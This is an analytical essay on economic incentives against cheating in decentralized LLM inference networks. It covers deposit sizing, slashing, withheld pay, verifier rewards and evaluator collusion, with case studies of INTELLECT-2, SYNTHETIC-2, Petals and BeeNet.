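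Suppose a network checks 1% of answers and bans any node that fails. A node that always cheats then lasts 100 answers on average. If registering a new identity is free and easy, the owner can register again and keep cheating, so the share of false answers stays about the same. A ban deters cheating only if the owner values the banned identity. Networks can make identities valuable by letting nodes earn trust over time, by limiting who gets one, or by requiring work or money first. Each method also puts some burden on honest newcomers.

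### What a newcomer has to give up

Earning a good record in a system like BOINC's adaptive replication takes an honest volunteer almost no extra effort, because they do the same work either way and the project absorbs the extra computation needed to check newcomers. But a cheat can earn a good record just as easily.

The probation that Gorbunov and colleagues designed requires anyone who wants extra identities to supply computing power for each one. But an honest newcomer also pays for electricity to do work the network doesn't use, and risks a ban if a single result goes missing.

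Wong describes a similar payment scheme, in which people must "deposit" computations before they receive any money. The scheme also bans everyone in a group whose results disagree. Wong objects that a saboteur could do the initial work and then use this rule to drive out honest people.

A network can also admit only people its organiser trusts. Petals' instructions, as mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, suggest a private network for sensitive data, and Pluralis Research decided who could contribute to its Agora training run. This works against people who sign up under new names, as long as the organiser can tell who they are. Volunteers may lose their anonymity, however, and the network shuts out honest people whom the organiser has no reason to trust.

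Finally, a network can require each node to pay a deposit. A node that fails a check loses some or all of it, a penalty that blockchain projects call slashing. A cheat who returns under a new name needs a new deposit. But an honest volunteer can't use the money while taking part and may lose it to a false alarm, and someone with a good graphics card but no savings can't join at all.

### How large the deposit has to be

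Let *p* be the probability that the network checks an answer, *g* what a node gains from a false answer that nobody checks, and *S* the deposit it loses if a check exposes it. A false answer then earns the node an average of

$$(1-p)\,g-pS,$$

so cheating loses money when

$$pS>(1-p)\,g.$$

If *p* is 1% and *g* is 1, the deposit *S* must exceed 99. If checks catch only 90% of the false answers they examine, the effective *p* falls to 0.9% and *S* must exceed 110.

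The condition also assumes that the network settles each answer before the node gives the next. Suppose a node gives 100 false answers before any verdict arrives and can lose its deposit only once. With *p* at 1%, it gains 99 on average from the unchecked answers and has a 63% chance of losing the deposit. A deposit of 99 would leave it with an average profit of 36, and the deposit would have to be more than 156 to deter it.

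All of this assumes that the cheat is trying to save money. Someone who wants to mislead a particular user gains as soon as the user acts on the false answer, even if a check exposes the node an hour later. If that person values the damage at *D*, the condition becomes *pS* > *D*. With *D* at 1,000 and *p* at 1%, the deposit would have to exceed 100,000. Even if the network checked every answer, the deposit would have to exceed 1,000, because a person who values the damage more than the deposit will accept losing it. Wong makes the same objection to payment schemes in general, arguing that financial losses are unlikely to deter a determined saboteur. A deposit large enough to deter one would exclude most volunteers.

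### When each penalty makes the next one smaller

Many systems take only part of the deposit when a node fails a check. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses what happens when such a node keeps cheating. It covers networks that use restaking, where money that already helps secure the Ethereum blockchain also serves as a node's deposit.

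Their starting point is the usual test for a single answer,

$$c\alpha S\ge\Delta,$$

where *c* is the probability of a check, α the share of the deposit that a failed check costs, and Δ what the node saves by running a cheaper model. The node keeps the saving even if a check exposes it, so the factor 1 − *p* from the earlier condition doesn't appear.

Suppose *c* is 1%, α is 20% and Δ is 1. A deposit of 500 just passes the test, since the average penalty is 1. After the first failed check, the deposit is 400 and the average penalty is 0.8, but the next false answer still saves the node 1. From then on, cheating pays. To make constant cheating unprofitable from the start, the deposit has to satisfy

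$$S\ge\frac{\Delta}{c\alpha}\left(1+\frac{\delta c\alpha}{1-\delta}\right).$$

Here δ is how much the node values the next round's earnings compared with this round's, and Shang and colleagues count one day as a round. It depends mostly on the chance that the node will still be in the network. A δ of 0.95 raises the required deposit from 500 to 519, 0.99 raises it to 599, and 0.999 raises it to about 1,500. The requirement rises because a node that expects to stay for years has more time to profit from a shrunken deposit.

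Shang and colleagues calculate from published settings that a node that always cheated would earn more than an honest one in three systems: 5.4% to 8.2% more in EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% more in VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% more in Sertn AVS. Nobody observed any node doing this, and the figures look too high. The paper's own formula gives a profit of only 0.14% to 0.24% with the settings it lists for Sertn AVS. The calculation also assumes a deposit that barely passes the single-answer test. The paper takes typical deposits on EigenLayer, the main restaking platform, to be 1,000 to 10,000 times the payment for one query, and even 1,000 times is about twice what the stricter condition requires in Sertn AVS.

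Taking the whole deposit at the first failed check prevents a node from continuing to cheat with a smaller deposit. In simulations of this rule, every cheating strategy did at least 84% worse than honest work. But the rule also makes false alarms very expensive. In the VeriLLM tests by Wang and colleagues, a check wrongly rejected 1.9% of honest results. At that rate, an honest node with 1% of its answers checked would lose its entire deposit about once every 5,300 answers.

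Shang and colleagues propose a middle course in which the network checks suspicious nodes more often, takes a larger share of the deposit from nodes with bad records, and keeps deposits at risk for a period after a node asks to leave (200 rounds, or more than six months, in their example). In a simulation where a failed check cost a node with a clean record 20% of its deposit, the most profitable constant rate of cheating still earned 2.9% more than honesty. Raising the penalty to 30% removed that advantage. Their proof covers only nodes that cheat at a constant rate above a chosen minimum, 10% of the time in the example, so it does not apply to a node that alters a single conversation.

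The design also treats every newcomer with some suspicion, so that no one can regain full trust just by registering under a new name. The paper gives a condition for when this stops a banned cheat from returning, but it can't be right as printed. It requires more initial suspicion when registration is more expensive, even though a higher fee should make returning less attractive.

### Holding back pay instead of asking for a deposit

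*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a peer-to-peer network where volunteers need almost no money to start. The network holds each payment for a week before releasing it. After a node has delivered an answer and both sides have signed a receipt, a public random number is drawn to determine whether the answer is checked. If a check exposes a false answer, the node loses everything it is still owed, and the network suspends its identity.

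Let *E* be the unpaid earnings and *d* the probability that a check recognises a false answer. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$p\,d\,E\ge g.$$

The more a node has earned, the fewer of its answers the network has to check. Lin and Zhang assume that *d* is 0.9 and that cheating saves as much as the full payment for a job, then double the required checking to be safe. The network checks both of a new node's first two jobs, then checks its tenth with a probability of 22% and its hundredth with a probability of 2.2%. A node that handles 2,000 jobs a day gets about 21 checks before it has a full week's pay on hold. After that, the network needs to repeat only about one of its jobs every three days, however many jobs it does.

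A cheat who comes back under a new name has no earnings on hold and has to go through the intensive checks again. For an honest volunteer, the price is a week's wait for the money, plus the risk of losing it to a false alarm. Lin and Zhang show that this risk decides whether the scheme can work at all. If *f* is the chance that a check wrongly rejects an honest answer, false alarms cost an honest node *pfE* per job. To keep that below a share ε of the pay *r* while still deterring cheats, the network needs

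$$\frac{f}{d}\le\frac{\varepsilon r}{g}.$$

Holding back more pay doesn't help, because the losses of honest and dishonest nodes grow together. If honest nodes will accept losing 1% of their income, *f* can be at most 0.9% under the same assumptions. The VeriLLM check, with an *f* of 1.9%, would exceed that limit.

The scheme has low overhead because it deters only people who want to save effort. For an established node with 2,000 jobs a day, the chance that a check exposes a given false answer is about one in 7,000, and the average penalty for that answer is two payments. The network therefore can't deter anyone who gains more than that from a false answer. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that a node may have something else to gain, such as selling users' prompts, and want to send outside machines only material that the user has agreed to share. They leave a full analysis of repeated cheating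 to future work.

### Paying verifiers who find nothing

Each of these conditions depends on somebody doing the checks. If a network pays verifiers only for the cheats they expose, they stop earning once the checks deter cheating. Suppose the electricity for one check costs a verifier 1 unit and one answer in 10,000 is false. The reward for exposing a cheat then has to exceed 10,000 units to make checking worthwhile. If verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. A fixed fee for every check avoids this problem but also pays verifiers who approve everything without looking.

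VeriLLM's commitments and rewards for agreement are meant to avoid both problems. Shang and colleagues assume an honest verifier and leave the incentives for challenging results as an open problem. Lin and Zhang assume that auditors don't collude with the nodes they check.

A method called Proof of Quality also pays for agreement, but it checks the quality of the finished answer. Evaluator nodes use small scoring models to rate the answer from 0 to 10, and the network combines their ratings. The node that produced the answer earns more for a higher combined rating, and evaluators earn more the closer their own ratings are to the combined one. This takes little computation, but a good rating doesn't show that the node ran the right model.

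*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested five evaluators on 2,000 answers and measured how well their ratings tracked answer quality, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for exact reversal. One evaluator scored −0.64 on question answering, so it tended to rate worse answers higher. Across all tasks, taking the average of the five ratings gave a score of 0.58, while taking the median gave 0.75.

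The median helped much less when most evaluators lied. In simulations where 80% of them inflated their ratings, payments to the nodes that wrote the answers rose by 39% to 45%, although the answers were no better. When 80% lowered their ratings instead, payments fell by 52% to 57%. The median produced the larger distortion in both cases because it follows the majority. Tian and colleagues also tried trusting evaluators less if they often disagreed with the consensus. This worked no better than a plain average because the dishonest evaluators shaped the consensus.

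These tests compared each answer with a known reference answer. Real evaluators would have a harder job because a network doesn't have a reference answer for a new question. The simulations also fixed the share of dishonest evaluators in advance and didn't cover a person who keeps adding identities until they have a majority.

### What Prime Intellect's public runs rejected

Prime Intellect used trusted validators, which avoided the problem of paying strangers to verify. In its INTELLECT-2 project, contributors' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the company used these answers to train a 32-billion-weight model. The launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, invited anyone to take part without permission and gave a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards as an example of sufficient hardware.

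*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), a technical report, describes how contributors joined the network. The contributor's software tested the machine, registered it on a public ledger and waited for an invitation from a central server. The invitation kept the server's address hidden from attackers. The report does not mention selecting who could join. It thanks 18 contributors by name.

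Contributors only generated and scored answers, while the company's own cluster did the training. Validators checked a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute. They compared TOPLOC fingerprints and tested whether a node had worked on its assigned problems, stopped its answers early or reported scores outside the permitted range. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), the network removed any node that submitted an invalid file. The technical report adds that the node also paid a penalty. Neither document gives the number of files that failed.

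The company also ran the server that assigned tasks, the directory of nodes and the relays that sent out new weights. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the server and the directory are possible single points of failure and that contributors have to trust them. They centralized the relays because nodes that exchanged weights directly would have seen one another's internet addresses, making attacks between them easier.

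SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect's public run with split models, had no waiting list and, according to the company, no cap on how much computing power anyone could contribute. This made it easy to join, but it also meant one party could supply any share of the network. Of the 1,253 participating GPUs, 736 were in machines with eight H100s or H200s each, so most of the computing power came from data-centre hardware rather than gaming PCs.

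Across 4 million samples, the network imposed 37 penalties. Prime Intellect counts all of them as false alarms, a rate of 0.000925%, which is about a thousand times lower than the 0.9% that Lin and Zhang's scheme could tolerate. The release doesn't explain how the company established that all 37 nodes were honest. If they were, the checks caught no cheats during the run, either because nobody cheated or because the checks missed those who did. The low false-alarm rate doesn't show which, because a check that accepted everything would raise no false alarms.

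The company released its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in November 2025. Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, a profile for investors, reports that the company trained it on 512 H200s.

### Petals and BeeNet

The public Petals network has neither deposits nor payments. As recognition, a volunteer who hosts at least ten of a model's layers can have their name shown on the network's public monitor, according to the copy of the Petals instructions kept by Ecosyste.ms. The developers never reported deploying their proposed validators, so users still seem to have no shared record of which nodes have cheated. Blocking a node by its identifier stops working once the owner changes the identifier.

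BeeNet, which Lin and Zhang present as an early example of their design, was live in October 2026. According to its operator's public pages, it admits outside contributors after a test, holds their earnings for seven days and pays them 70% of the price in credits. Both sides sign receipts. But the operator runs the audits and keeps the accounts, so contributors have to trust it on both. Lin and Zhang want to hand these powers over in stages, starting with a public log of all jobs.

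All 32 requests sent to BeeNet succeeded. For the 16 that asked for the most likely token at every step, each of the two models tested gave identical text every time. Every answer came from machines labelled as the same cluster of RTX 4090s, so the test shows that repeating a job can work as a check when the hardware matches. It didn't include any false answers or a mix of volunteers' machines, so it doesn't measure how many cheats BeeNet would catch.

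BeeNet's payments may also be too low to cover the electricity that honest work uses. A contributor earns $0.056 per million tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that, at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, a 350-watt card handling one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity to produce that many. If the card handles several requests together and produces 400 tokens a second, the electricity costs only $0.019. A volunteer who rarely gets several requests at once therefore loses money by being honest and could save more than a full payment by cheating. The doubled checking rate in Lin and Zhang's example would still be enough to offset that saving, but it wouldn't give the volunteer a reason to stay.

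### Documented cheating

Wong reports that SETI@home's managers caught volunteers claiming credit for tasks they hadn't completed, to move up the list of top contributors. The credit had no cash value, which contradicts Lin and Zhang's claim that nobody has a motive to cheat in volunteer computing because it pays nothing. SYNTHETIC-2 also had a public leaderboard.

The documented cheating in paid services concerns which model the customer gets. Lin and Zhang cite *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), in which Yage Zhang and colleagues documented deceptive claims about models in "shadow APIs", a market for paid access to models. This confirms that some sellers substitute one model for another, which most published checks are designed to detect. It doesn't show how often volunteers do the same, and neither INTELLECT-2 nor SYNTHETIC-2 published a count of confirmed cheats.
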